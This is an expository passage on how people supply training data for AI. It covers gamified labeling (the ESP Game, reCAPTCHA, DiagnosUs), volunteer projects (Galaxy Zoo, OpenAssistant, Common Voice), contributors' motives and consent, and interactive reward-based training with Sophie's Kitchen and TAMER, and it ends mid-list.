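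The labels are accurate partly because they are ordinary. Von Ahn and Dabbish note that most players would label photographs of a university's professors "man" or "woman". They suggest special rooms for particular groups, such as that university's students, who could type the professors' names. The game also rewards players for agreeing, even when they are wrong. Two players who both mistake a camel spider for a scorpion will score. A zoologist who types the right name will probably not score until she and her partner both type a simpler word.

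### What kept people playing

Von Ahn and Dabbish took the number of players as evidence that the game was fun. More than 80% of players played on more than one day, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each. At the average rate, 1,000 games would produce nearly 10,000 labels, whereas the average player helped produce fewer than 200. A game like this may therefore depend heavily on a few people who play far more than the rest.

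A reporter for Science News wrote that she found it hard to stop playing and hoped her partner's thoughts would match hers so that she could rise on the list of top players. The players were unpaid and may have played for enjoyment, for the ranking or to help computers. We can't tell which from the usage figures, but they do show that thousands of people will label pictures without pay, which few had done when the task wasn't a game.

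Researchers call such designs *games with a purpose*. Von Ahn, Liu and Blum's *Peekaboom* describes a later one, in which people's play recorded which parts of a picture belonged to which object. ImageNet's paid workers did similar work when they drew boxes around objects. The idea inspired biologists to build Foldit, in which players compete to find the best structure for a protein. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed a game in which players would watch security cameras and raise the alarm if they saw a crime. That one seems less likely to be fun, since on most cameras nothing happens for hours.

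### reCAPTCHA: a known word and an unknown one

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, typically by asking visitors to read distorted letters. When Carnegie Mellon University launched reCAPTCHA in 2007, von Ahn estimated that people solved at least 60 million CAPTCHAs a day at about ten seconds each, or more than 150,000 hours of work that served no other purpose. His team wanted to use this time to transcribe old books and newspapers. Software for reading scanned pages failed on about a fifth of the words in older prints with faded ink and yellowed paper.

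A security check needs a known answer, but the words worth transcribing are the ones nobody has read yet. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues' *reCAPTCHA* (2008) solved this by showing two words at once. One was a control word whose answer the system already had, a kind of gold question, and the other was unknown. Both were distorted and appeared in random order, so a visitor could not easily tell which was which and had to try to read both. If she got the control word right, the system let her through and recorded her other answer as a plausible guess.

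In one reCAPTCHA example, the control word is "overlooks" and the unknown word is "morning". Two reading programs have already tried the unknown word. Suppose one read it as "moming" and the other as "mornlng". Each program's guess counts as half a vote and each person's as one vote, and a spelling needs 2.5 votes to be accepted. If the first three visitors all type "morning", that spelling gets three votes and is accepted. Because those three people agreed with one another and not with either program, "morning" also becomes a control word for later visitors. If one of the programs had read it correctly, the spelling would have reached 2.5 votes after two people.

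About 68% of the words needed answers from only two people, and 4% needed six or more or were unreadable. To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had professionals transcribe 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, published between 1860 and 1970. Of 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% right, while a standard reading program alone got 83.5%. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, and the professionals' transcripts had originally contained 189. In reCAPTCHA's first year, people using more than 40,000 websites deciphered over 440 million words, enough for about 17,600 books.

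Reading a word suits this kind of voting because most people who can read English will independently reach the same answer. Many visitors will also make an honest attempt out of self-interest, since a careless answer can mean repeating the test.

### Help without consent

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later used it for its own street images. In January 2015 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had been given the test when she opened a Gmail account, sued the company. Her complaint, quoted in *Gmail Terms of Service Apply to reCAPTCHA During Account Formation* on Eric Goldman's blog, said that users were transcribing books and newspapers and deciphering addresses in Street View pictures. She argued that the second of the test's two words was unnecessary for security, and that Google profited from it without paying or telling the people who typed it.

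The usual reply is that the security check was needed anyway. Von Ahn and colleagues had some evidence that transcription didn't make it slower. They timed 1,000 people on a conventional seven-letter CAPTCHA and another 1,000 on the two-word version, and the averages were 13.5 and 13.1 seconds. Two English words are about as quick to type as seven random letters. The transcription also helped security, because it supplied new control words that reading programs had already failed to recognise.

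This is a good answer to the complaint about wasted time, although a single English word would presumably have been even quicker. It does not answer the complaint about consent. People who have to pass a security check have agreed, at most, to prove that they are human, and nobody asked them whether they also wanted to improve a company's maps.

A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2016. According to Courthouse News, she found no evidence that Rojas-Lozano would have refused the Gmail account if Google had disclosed its profit from the second word. Most people probably wouldn't have refused either, but that shows only that they wanted the account more than they minded a few seconds of typing. The court also held that completing a CAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the relevant consumer law. Goldman, a law professor, found this odd, remarking in *Google Can Derive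 Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016) that people normally think of goods and services as covering everything a market offers.

Some users did like the idea of helping. Von Ahn and colleagues report that people complained less after a site switched to reCAPTCHA, and that many bloggers praised it for helping to digitise human knowledge. But bloggers who write about a security check are not typical users, and they were praising an effort to digitise old books. Their goodwill, like that of Wikidata's contributors, might not have extended to work done for a company's profit, such as reading house numbers for Google's maps.

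### DiagnosUs: labeling as practice

Medical images are harder to label than pictures of everyday objects, and doctors' time is expensive. Erik Duhaime was writing his thesis at MIT when he noticed how many hours his wife, a medical student, spent on flash cards and quizzes. MIT News' *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* describes how he founded Centaur Labs to turn this kind of studying into labels. Users of its phone app, DiagnosUs, compete to judge skin lesions, heart sounds, brain recordings and other cases, and the most accurate win small cash prizes. The company sells the combined labels to developers of medical AI.

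Centaur uses gold questions, which experts have labeled, to teach users as well as to check them. The app shows the correct answer as soon as a user answers a gold question, but may show only a thank-you message after an unlabeled case. Users can't tell beforehand which cases are gold questions, so they have to take care with all of them to get a good score. A public leaderboard ranks users by their results, usually their accuracy on the gold questions.

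Most users win nothing. In Epping, Caplin and colleagues' *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (2026), 78 people entered a contest to identify abnormal white blood cells. First prize was $30, seventh was $5, and the next five places earned $1 each. Only people who labeled at least 200 images could win. Duhaime says most people earn "coffee money", although one doctor in eastern Europe has made about $10,000.

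The most detailed test of the method is Duggan, Jin and colleagues' *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024). Duhaime and a colleague from Centaur were among the co-authors. Users watched short lung ultrasound clips and judged whether each showed no B-lines (bright streaks that are a sign of congestion), separate B-lines, or merged ones. Six experts labeled 195 clips for feedback and another 198 for the final test.

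DiagnosUs kept a running score of each user's accuracy on the last 50 clips with known answers, and counted a user's opinions only while that score was at least 80%. In eight days 426 people gave 99,238 opinions, but only 34,363 of these, from 114 people, counted. An unlabeled clip received a label once one answer led by three votes or the clip had 15 opinions, and the app then used that label to give feedback to other users. This saves the experts a great deal of work, but if the crowd settles on a wrong answer, the app will teach that answer to other users.

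The crowd's majority answer matched the experts' majority on 87.9% of the test clips. Individual experts matched the experts' majority on 85.0% on average, which was not a significant difference. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's vote helped decide that majority. When Duggan and colleagues instead compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%. The crowd scored 87.4% against the same answers.

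The overall figure hides an important weakness:

| What the clip showed | Test clips | Crowd | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Answering "no B-lines" every time would have been correct for 70% of the clips. The crowd was excellent at recognising healthy-looking lungs but missed half of the subtler cases, where a doctor would most want help. There were only 36 of these subtler clips, so the crowd may have done worse than the experts on them by chance. Duggan and colleagues suggest sending an expert the clips the crowd disagrees on. This seems sensible, since the experts also disagreed more about the clips the crowd got wrong.

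The DiagnosUs prizes totaled $1,100, or about one cent per opinion, which is what a Mechanical Turk worker got for saying whether a picture showed a dog. DiagnosUs could get medical judgments at this price partly because it did not have to pay everyone, and partly because its users hoped to get something besides money.

Practice doesn't help if the image lacks the information labelers need. In Weir, Li and colleagues' *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), DiagnosUs users judged patients' Fitzpatrick skin type from close-up photographs. The scale describes how easily someone burns and tans, so dermatologists had determined each patient's type by asking the patient. The users' labels matched the dermatologists' only 55.8% of the time.

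### Do the labelers get better?

The App Store describes DiagnosUs as an educational game, and the best evidence that its users learn comes from Barfuss, Nascimento and colleagues' *On-demand EEG education through competition* (2023). Users judged whether a waveform marked in a ten-second recording of brain activity was a type of discharge associated with epilepsy, and saw the experts' verdict after each answer. The 901 people who answered at least 100 questions improved on average from about 68% correct to 81% over 1,000 questions, and about 10% of them reached the experts' level of 90%. Only one user answered enough questions to see the same waveform twice, so the others could not have improved by memorising answers.

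The percentages come from a curve that Barfuss and colleagues fitted to each user's answers:

p(n) = a(n/5,000)^b

Here p(n) is the chance of answering question n correctly, a is the user's accuracy at question 5,000, and b is her rate of learning. When b is 0.02, which is roughly the average, each doubling of the number of questions multiplies her accuracy by about 1.014. Going from 50 questions to 100 therefore improves her accuracy by the same proportion as going from 500 to 1,000. About half of the average gain came in the first 50 questions, but a formula of this shape always puts much of the improvement at the start.

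Some of the gain may not reflect better medical skill. Nine experts who already knew how to read these recordings took a similar test and also improved, from 81% to 90%, probably because they got used to the task and to the judgments of the experts who had set the answers. The 32 epilepsy specialists among the app's users ended at 78%, slightly below people with no training in neurology. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the app never asked anyone to find a suspicious waveform in a long recording, which is a large part of the real job. They did not test whether users remembered what they had learned or read recordings better in a clinic. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the app.

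Duggan and colleagues also saw users improve, reaching about 80% accuracy after about 75 test clips, while the experts' accuracy stayed level. But the average at each point included only the users who were still playing. If the weaker users gave up early, the average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

Another study, McNeil, Parks and colleagues' *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (2023), found no learning. DiagnosUs users outlined diseased skin, and the 37 who marked at least 100 test images were no better at the end than at the start. The task was harder than answering yes or no, and feedback was much rarer. McNeil and colleagues randomly assigned users to see the correct outline after one image in four or one in fourteen. Crowds of the same size misjudged the affected area by 9 percentage points with more feedback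 and 11 with less, so feedback seems to have helped somewhat, perhaps early on or by making people take more care.

It is less clear whether users come to the app to learn. Centaur tells its customers that competition and practice, as well as cash, motivate users, but none of these studies asked users about their motives. Duhaime says that about half of users are medical students and the rest are mostly doctors, nurses and other medical professionals, but the studies found a more mixed group. Of the 901 people in the EEG study, 43% were healthcare students, 15% were healthcare professionals, and 36% worked in other fields and presumably were not preparing for an exam.

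Andrews Gyabaah, a medical student in Ghana, was one of two students who beat a conference of about 50 epilepsy specialists in a DiagnosUs contest. He told the company that runs the app that he had started for the money and then found it was helping him in the clinic. His interest followed the reward, the reverse of what happened to the children in the drawing experiment. His account is limited evidence, though, because he is one very successful user and was speaking to the company.

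### When the fun, the obligation or the learning stops

Only enjoyment kept people playing the ESP Game, and they could leave as soon as they were bored. This limited the labels it could collect. Taboo words made a picture harder to label each time it came up, and the server stopped showing it once it was no longer fun, even if an expert could have added more labels. The game no longer appears to be in use.

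reCAPTCHA didn't need anyone to enjoy it. People solved it for as long as a website demanded it, and would have had no reason to spend a minute on it otherwise. Its weak point was progress in AI. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that any program able to read their control words would also be an advance in reading scanned text. Such a program would make the words useless as a security check and make the human readers unnecessary at the same time.

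reCAPTCHA is still running as a security service, but Google has changed its terms. Since April 2026, as Sheik, a member of Google's staff, announced in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from data controller to data processor* (2026), the websites that use it decide what happens to their visitors' personal data. Google told customers that it would process the data strictly for their use in the reCAPTCHA service. This seems to leave little room for using visitors' answers to improve its maps, although a label such as "bus" on a street photograph is not obviously personal data.

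DiagnosUs offers practice, competition and money, so a user who has stopped learning may stay for the prizes. Many don't stay long enough to learn much. Of the 2,270 people who tried the EEG contest, 60% answered fewer than 100 questions, which took the average user less than six minutes. The organisers occasionally launched short contests to keep people interested. No study has tested which users would carry on for the practice alone if there were no prizes.

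The app was still open in 2026, and in *DiagnosUs*, a page of its customer documentation, Centaur Labs claims thousands of active users. On its recruiting page, the company now presents the app to students and nurses mainly as a flexible way to earn extra money. For complex projects, it hires clinicians and trainees as contractors and pays them by the hour or task.

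## Volunteers: Galaxy Zoo and OpenAssistant

Some people label data or write examples without pay because they support the project. Since 2007, Galaxy Zoo volunteers have described the shapes of galaxies for astronomers. In 2023, OpenAssistant volunteers wrote and ranked conversations so that anyone could build a chatbot like ChatGPT. Both projects told volunteers what they were collecting, but the answers from Galaxy Zoo's first volunteers became training data for AI only later.

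### Sorting galaxies by shape

A galaxy's shape holds clues to its history, since a collision, for example, can leave a galaxy distorted. Telescopes photograph far more galaxies than astronomers have time to look at. One graduate student sorted 50,000 in a week, but only by doing nothing else. *Galaxy Zoo* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2009) reports that BBC radio covered the new website three days after its launch, and that by the end of the next day more than 35,000 volunteers had made nearly 1.5 million classifications.

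In the first version of Galaxy Zoo, volunteers decided little more than whether a galaxy was spiral or elliptical. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) describes a more detailed version, in which 83,943 volunteers classified 304,122 galaxies over 14 months. The new version had 11 questions in a decision tree, so each answer determined the next question.

Suppose the picture shows a spiral galaxy from above. The volunteer first says whether the object is smooth, has features or a disk, or is a star or a fault in the image. She chooses the second option. The next question is whether it could be a disk seen from the side, and she says no. She then says whether she sees a bar through the centre and whether she sees spiral arms. If she sees arms, she says how tightly they wind and how many there are. Finally, she judges the size of the central bulge and says whether anything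 looks odd. If she had called the galaxy smooth, the next question would have been how round it was, and she would have skipped the questions about arms. She needs no knowledge of astronomy, and she can't choose which galaxies she gets.

### From votes to probabilities

Galaxies in the main sample typically received 44 classifications. For each answer, astronomers calculate a *vote fraction*, the number of people who chose it divided by the number who answered the question. Suppose 40 people classify a galaxy. Thirty see features, 24 of those 30 say it is not a disk seen from the side, and 12 of those 24 see a bar. The vote fraction for a bar is 12/24, or 0.5. The other 16 people don't count because they never saw the question about a bar.

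Some volunteers click more or less at random, so Willett and colleagues gave less weight to people who often disagreed with everyone else. Suppose the vote fractions for three possible answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A volunteer who picks the first answer scores 0.7 for it, plus 0.8 and 0.9 for rejecting the other two, which averages 0.8. One who picks the third averages only 0.4. Her mean score over everything she has answered, *κ*, then sets the weight *w* of her votes:

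*w* = min(1, (*κ*/0.6)^8.5)

Volunteers with a mean of 0.6 or more, about 95% of them, keep a full vote, while a volunteer with a mean of 0.5 gets about a fifth of one. An expert who usually agrees with the other volunteers therefore keeps a full vote even if she correctly disagrees with them about a few strange galaxies.

A second correction accounts for distance, since faraway galaxies look small and faint and fewer people notice their bars and arms. Willett and colleagues assumed that galaxies of the same true size and brightness have the same mix of shapes, on average, at every distance in the survey. Suppose votes for "features" outnumber votes for "smooth" by two to one among nearby galaxies of a given size and brightness, but are even among distant ones. The correction doubles the ratio of "features" to "smooth" votes for the distant galaxies, so a vote fraction of 0.5 for features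 becomes a probability of 2/3.

Astronomers can use the corrected fractions as estimates of the probability that a galaxy has a given feature. But a split vote may also mean that the feature is faint. Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021), in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, note that experts tended to call a bar weak when between 20% and 50% of volunteers had reported it. The project therefore replaced the answers "yes" and "no" with "strong", "weak" and "no". Experts had found bars in 220 galaxies. A majority of volunteers reported a bar in 120 of these galaxies under the old question, and in 184 under the new one. Many volunteers had apparently noticed the weak bars before but hadn't thought they deserved a "yes".

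### Training networks on the votes

By 2019 the pictures were arriving faster than volunteers could classify them. Walmsley and colleagues estimated that collecting 40 classifications for each of their 314,000 galaxies would have taken about eight years, so they trained neural networks on the volunteers' votes instead. The networks learned to predict how the votes would split, whereas ImageNet's builders had reduced their workers' votes to a single label.

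The networks also helped decide which galaxies volunteers saw, a method known as active learning. Walmsley and colleagues ran slightly altered copies of a network on the same picture. If one copy gives a 5% chance that volunteers will see features and another gives 95%, at least one is badly wrong, and the volunteers' answers will correct it. If both give 50%, the average prediction is the same, but the picture is probably just ambiguous and more votes would teach the network little. Pictures on which the copies disagreed received about 40 classifications, and the others received at least five.

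On galaxies where the volunteers largely agreed, the finished networks gave the same answer about 99% of the time. Across all galaxies, they were about as accurate as a group of 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question.

A later model, Zoobot, learned from over 100 million volunteer votes on 820,000 pictures, according to *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), a paper on processing images from the Euclid space telescope. A companion paper, *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2025), explains how 9,976 volunteers adapted Zoobot to the new telescope in one month. The model then described about 378,000 galaxies by itself. This catalogue took weeks, while earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues had taken three and a half to five years. Euclid should eventually show the detailed shapes of about 100 million galaxies, far too many for volunteers to classify.

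The organisers of the Euclid campaign left out most of the small, featureless galaxies, partly because a computer can classify these "blobs" easily and partly because too many of them might put volunteers off. As a result, nearly half of the galaxies in the final catalogue were smaller or fainter than any the volunteers had seen, so Walmsley and colleagues could not check the model's answers for those galaxies against volunteers' votes.

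Galaxy Zoo was still starting new projects in late 2026. In *Show Off Your Art Skills in Galaxy Zoo*, Sanderson (2026) invited volunteers to draw the faint shells that collisions leave around some galaxies. NASA (2026) reported that Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo and now hosts many other projects, reached one billion classifications in July.

### What Galaxy Zoo's volunteers said about their reasons

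Raddick and colleagues first needed a list of possible motives. They interviewed 22 volunteers, read 826 posts on the project's forum, and sorted the reasons they found into twelve categories. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo*, then put these categories to a much larger group. In November 2008 they advertised a survey in the project's newsletter, when about 175,000 people had registered, and later they advertised it on the forum. They analysed 10,992 responses. People rated each motive from 1 to 7 and then picked the most important one:

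| Main motive | Share |
|---|---|
| Contributing to original scientific research | 39.8% |
| Interest in astronomy | 12.4% |
| Seeing galaxies that few people have seen | 10.4% |
| Beauty of the images | 8.9% |
| Amazement at the scale of the universe | 8.3% |
| Interest in science | 6.8% |
| Interest in the Galaxy Zoo project | 4.1% |
| Being happy to help | 2.8% |
| Fun | 2.8% |
| Learning about astronomy | 1.6% |
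| Another reason | 1.3% |
| Using the site to teach others | 0.7% |
| Meeting people with similar interests | 0.2% |

On the seven-point scale, people rated their interest in science (6.2 on average) above contributing to research (5.9), but nearly six times as many chose contributing as their main reason. These results are compatible, since a person can be very interested in science without that being what brings her to this particular website. The rating scale alone would not have shown which main motive was most common.

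Only 2.8% chose "I am happy to help", so most people who wanted to contribute apparently cared about research in particular, not just about being useful. But "excited to contribute to original scientific research" may also have seemed the more respectable answer.

Contributing to research is neither a clearly intrinsic nor a clearly extrinsic motive. People who gave beauty or fun as their main reason rated contributing lower than other volunteers did, which suggests that some volunteers came mainly for the galaxies and others mainly for the science.

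Some less common motives may matter more once people have joined. In interviews for *Managing the Public to Manage Data* (2017), some volunteers valued being treated as equals in the scientific work, and others hoped to make a chance discovery. This was realistic, since a volunteer had already found a strange glowing object that astronomers named Hanny's Voorwerp after her. Some interviewees also mentioned friendships from the forum, although only 16 people in the survey had given meeting others as their main motive.

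### Who is missing from the survey

Only about 6% of registered volunteers answered, and they were probably the keener ones, as in most surveys of volunteers. The newsletter offered respondents early access to Galaxy Zoo 2, which may have added to this bias because it would appeal mostly to people who wanted to classify more galaxies.

About 82% of respondents were men, and nearly 70% of the Americans aged 25 or over had at least a bachelor's degree. Men between 50 and 65 were especially common compared with American internet users. We can't tell how well these figures represent all Galaxy Zoo volunteers, rather than just those who answer surveys about it. Raddick and colleagues also excluded everyone under 18.

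None of the twelve motives involves AI, because in 2008 the volunteers were classifying galaxies for people to study. The survey is good evidence that many of them wanted to help scientists, but not that they wanted to teach a machine. Their main reason could well still apply when volunteers train neural networks, since the networks produce catalogues for the same kind of research. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) describes rules for using AI on the platform, which Zooniverse staff drew up after a year of discussion with volunteers, project leaders and outside experts.

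### OpenAssistant: writing both sides of the conversation

OpenAssistant's volunteers knew from the start that they were teaching an AI system. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the examples and ratings used to train it belonged to OpenAI, and few researchers could afford to buy their own. LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for AI research, set out with a group of open-source programmers to collect a free alternative.

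Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, explain how volunteers built each conversation as a tree. One person writes an opening request, such as "How do I descale a kettle?" Others check that it isn't spam and rate its quality. Two more people, playing the assistant, might then each write an answer. Someone playing the user might reply to the first answer by asking whether vinegar is safe, and someone else might reply to the second by asking how often to descale the kettle. Each branch can grow further. Any path from the opening request downwards reads as a normal conversation, although every message in it may come from a different person.

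Volunteers also ranked competing answers from best to worst, which supplied the comparisons for a reward model. The project divided the work into single messages, so nobody had to finish a conversation, and even one answer from a volunteer who never came back was usable.

More than 13,500 volunteers took part in OpenAssistant. The dataset published in 2023 contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. About 8,600 of the messages were machine-written. Volunteers liked writing opening requests so much that the site had to pick by lottery which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 never got beyond the first message, and only 10,968 were complete.

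Writing an answer took much more effort and often some research, so the site gave more points for it. Volunteers earned further points if others ranked their answer highly, and lost points if others marked it as spam. The points counted towards levels and public leaderboards but couldn't be exchanged for anything. Many users said they enjoyed answering most because the topics were so varied. Others pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and the moderators banned them for it. These volunteers were unpaid, so piece rates can't explain why they took this shortcut, but they might have done it for the points.

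Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant contributors through the project's chat server and received 270 replies. They report "strong diversity" in motives, but the respondents were much less diverse demographically: 89% were men, and the median age was 26. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before.

Almost 96% of respondents said they were glad they had contributed, but only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. So at least a third were glad to have helped without saying they enjoyed the work. They may have valued the goal of a free assistant, or being part of something. As with Galaxy Zoo, the survey mostly reached people who had stayed involved.

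The organisers declared OpenAssistant finished in October 2023 and stopped accepting contributions. They published a final, larger dataset, which researchers can still download. By then, companies were releasing capable open models of their own, so volunteers who had wanted a free alternative to ChatGPT had less reason to write messages for the project.

### An AI that works in one's own language

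Companies have less reason to collect data in languages with few speakers or few wealthy customers, so some speakers do it themselves. Mozilla launched Common Voice in 2017 to collect recordings for speech recognition. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and others listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. The collection now covers well over a hundred languages. Some of the largest sets of recordings are in Catalan, Kinyarwanda and Esperanto, so the number of speakers doesn't decide how much data a language gets. Local campaigns help a great deal, and publicity also mattered for OpenAssistant, where Spanish came second to English after well-known figures in Spanish-speaking AI circles promoted the project.

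Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's research arm, did something similar for chatbots. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote and corrected roughly 204,000 requests and answers in 65 languages. Cohere released the data in 2024 and has since published several models under the Aya name. Common Voice is still collecting recordings, and in 2025 Mozilla moved its downloads to a new platform where communities can set terms for the use of their data.

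The volunteers in both projects could expect to benefit from software that understands them. But a Catalan speaker can use Catalan speech recognition whether or not she recorded any sentences for it, so the people who contribute probably also care about the language or its other speakers.

### When a few people do much of the work

A small number of very active users wrote a large part of the OpenAssistant dataset. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. A model trained on the data learns their idea of a helpful answer, including their tone, favourite topics and views on what needs a warning.

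Galaxy Zoo's design limits this problem. The project counts only one classification per person for each galaxy, so if 44 volunteers classify a galaxy, even the most active one contributes about 2% of the vote. She can slightly influence the classifications of thousands of galaxies but can't decide any of them alone. In OpenAssistant, one volunteer writes each answer, so someone who writes 1,000 answers is the only author of all 1,000. Other people's rankings may push the bad ones down, but they can't add the answers that someone else would have written.

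Even very active volunteers can harm Galaxy Zoo's data if they are careless. Walmsley and colleagues found that 643 people, or 1.1% of volunteers in two of the campaigns, had dismissed more than half of their pictures as faulty. This group made 11% of all classifications, averaging about 750 each, roughly ten times the average for everyone else. Dismissing a picture ends the questions and brings up the next galaxy, so the researchers suspect that these people mainly wanted to look at lots of galaxies. If so, they took part for enjoyment and had little interest in the labels. The project discarded their classifications.

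In Galaxy Zoo 2, by contrast, the least reliable volunteers had classified fewer than ten galaxies on average. Willett and colleagues could not tell whether people improved with practice or the careless ones soon left.

Uneven participation also makes the surveys of motives harder to interpret. Each respondent counts once in a survey, but some volunteers contribute far more data than others. If the few who do most of the work have unusual motives, the most common motive among volunteers may not be the one behind most of the data.

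### Reluctant contributors

Volunteers elsewhere have learned that work they gave for one purpose now trains commercial AI. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew it was being used and had the choice.

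One interviewee, referred to as Sabrina, is an unpaid moderator on a website whose content trains language models. She knows this because she is also a researcher, but says most of her fellow moderators don't think about it. She calls herself "a reluctant participant". She could stop helping the AI companies only by leaving the community, which means a lot to her, so she stays, and someone who looked only at her behaviour would conclude that she didn't mind.

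Another interviewee, Katie, did stop contributing. She was tagging photographs of border crossings as a paid annotator on Mechanical Turk when she realised that the labels might serve a purpose she opposed. She later campaigned for data workers' rights. The interviews show that people may keep contributing to something they object to, and that a paid worker may give up income because of the same objection. But Ajmani and colleagues interviewed only 12 people and recruited partly through activists' mailing lists, so the study can't establish how common such feelings are.

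In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its content. Some contributors deleted their most popular answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

Stack Overflow replied that posts become part of a collective effort and remain useful to others even when their authors no longer want them on the site. Under its terms, contributors license their posts permanently. The two companies had promised that ChatGPT would credit the Stack Overflow community when it used the site's answers.

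The point about usefulness is strong, because deleting an answer hurts the next programmer with the same problem far more than it hurts OpenAI. Copies of the site's older answers were also already circulating widely, so deleting them could do little to keep them out of AI training. The licence is a weaker reply to the protesters. It allows commercial reuse with credit, but many people accepted it years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. They had agreed to let others copy their answers, which is not quite the same as wanting to help build a product that might replace the site.

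Contributors who object can still withhold future answers, but it is hard to measure how many have done so. Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared, and much of that fall must come from programmers who now ask a chatbot instead. The figures don't show whether volunteers stopped answering because they felt exploited or because they had fewer questions to answer.

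## Training a software agent by reward and punishment: Sophie's Kitchen and TAMER

Someone who trains a learning agent live sees what it learns within seconds, whereas Galaxy Zoo's volunteers and Mechanical Turk's workers rarely saw what a machine learned from their answers. The trainer, who doesn't have to know how to program, watches the agent act on a screen and presses one key for good and another for bad, and its next moves change.

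### Reinforcement learning in outline

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that gives the agent a number, the *reward*, after each action. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as an arrangement of objects in a kitchen. It picks an *action*, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its way of picking actions is its *policy*. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later.

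Many agents keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*,*a*), of the total future reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. A standard method called Q-learning corrects the estimate after each action:

new *Q*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *α*(*r* + *γ* × best *Q* in the next state − *Q*(*s*,*a*))

Here *r* is the reward and *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate for picking up the eggs is 0.2, the reward is 0.5, the best estimate in the next state is 0.4, and *α* and *γ* are both 0.5. The action turned out to be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the estimate moves halfway there, from 0.2 to 0.45. Repeated updates gradually spread a reward at the end of a task back to the actions that led to it, but this can take thousands of attempts. A person who comments on each action might shorten the process, and nobody would have to write a reward rule.

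### Baking a cake with Sophie

In the mid-2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab built a computer game, *Sophie's Kitchen*, to find out how people teach such an agent. Sophie, a software character in a simulated kitchen, can turn left or right and pick up, put down and use objects. The player has to teach Sophie to bake a cake on its own. The player can't give Sophie instructions, but can move a slider to send it a reward between −1 and 1, which it uses for Q-learning.

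Eighteen people came to the lab to play, and all but one succeeded. Q-learning assumes that a reward is feedback on the action just finished, but players also used rewards to encourage the action they wanted next. For example, a player who sees Sophie facing the bowl might push the slider up to encourage the agent to pick it up. The algorithm then credits whatever Sophie did before, which may have been putting down the flour. Players tried to steer the agent this way even though their instructions said they could only give feedback.

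Players also rewarded more than they punished, perhaps because they wanted to encourage Sophie as well as grade it. A later version of the game let players aim a reward at Sophie itself. In *Teachable robots*, a summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article, MacQuarrie (2012) reports that this made the numbers of positive and negative rewards more even. This is consistent with some of the earlier praise having been encouragement, but it doesn't show whether players thought a program could be encouraged or were just teaching as they would teach a child.

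Players changed their strategy as they learned how Sophie behaved, so the agent's behaviour could improve their teaching. In another version, Sophie responded to a negative reward by undoing its last action if it could. MacQuarrie reports that players of this version felt less ignored when they criticised Sophie, and that Sophie learned faster.

### Adding guidance and gaze

Since players insisted on steering, Thomaz and Breazeal gave them a way to do it. In the new version, a player could point out an object, and Sophie would choose among the actions that involved it. People with no special expertise played with or without this option:

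| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions taken | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |

The improvement was large, and it came from information that people had been trying to give all along. Some improvement was to be expected, because pointing at the eggs gives the agent more information than a number does.

Thomaz and Breazeal then made Sophie look for one second at each object it was considering before it acted. When several options had similar estimates, it looked around for longer, so players could see that it was uncertain. The researchers tested this online with more than 75 people. Players who saw the gaze gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 36% for players who didn't see it. This was a modest shift towards giving guidance when Sophie needed it.

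### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

Thomaz and Breazeal kept Q-learning and added to it, whereas Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced it with an algorithm called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They reasoned that a person who judges an action has already thought about its consequences. In Tetris, for instance, a piece that leaves a hole underneath does no immediate harm, but the trainer can see that it will cause trouble later and presses the negative key right away. The agent therefore only has to learn a function *H*(*s*,*a*), which predicts the trainer's feedback for action *a* in state *s*, and doesn't have to work out the long-term consequences itself.

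At each step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It calculates *H*(*s*,*a*) for every action available.
2. It takes the action with the highest value.
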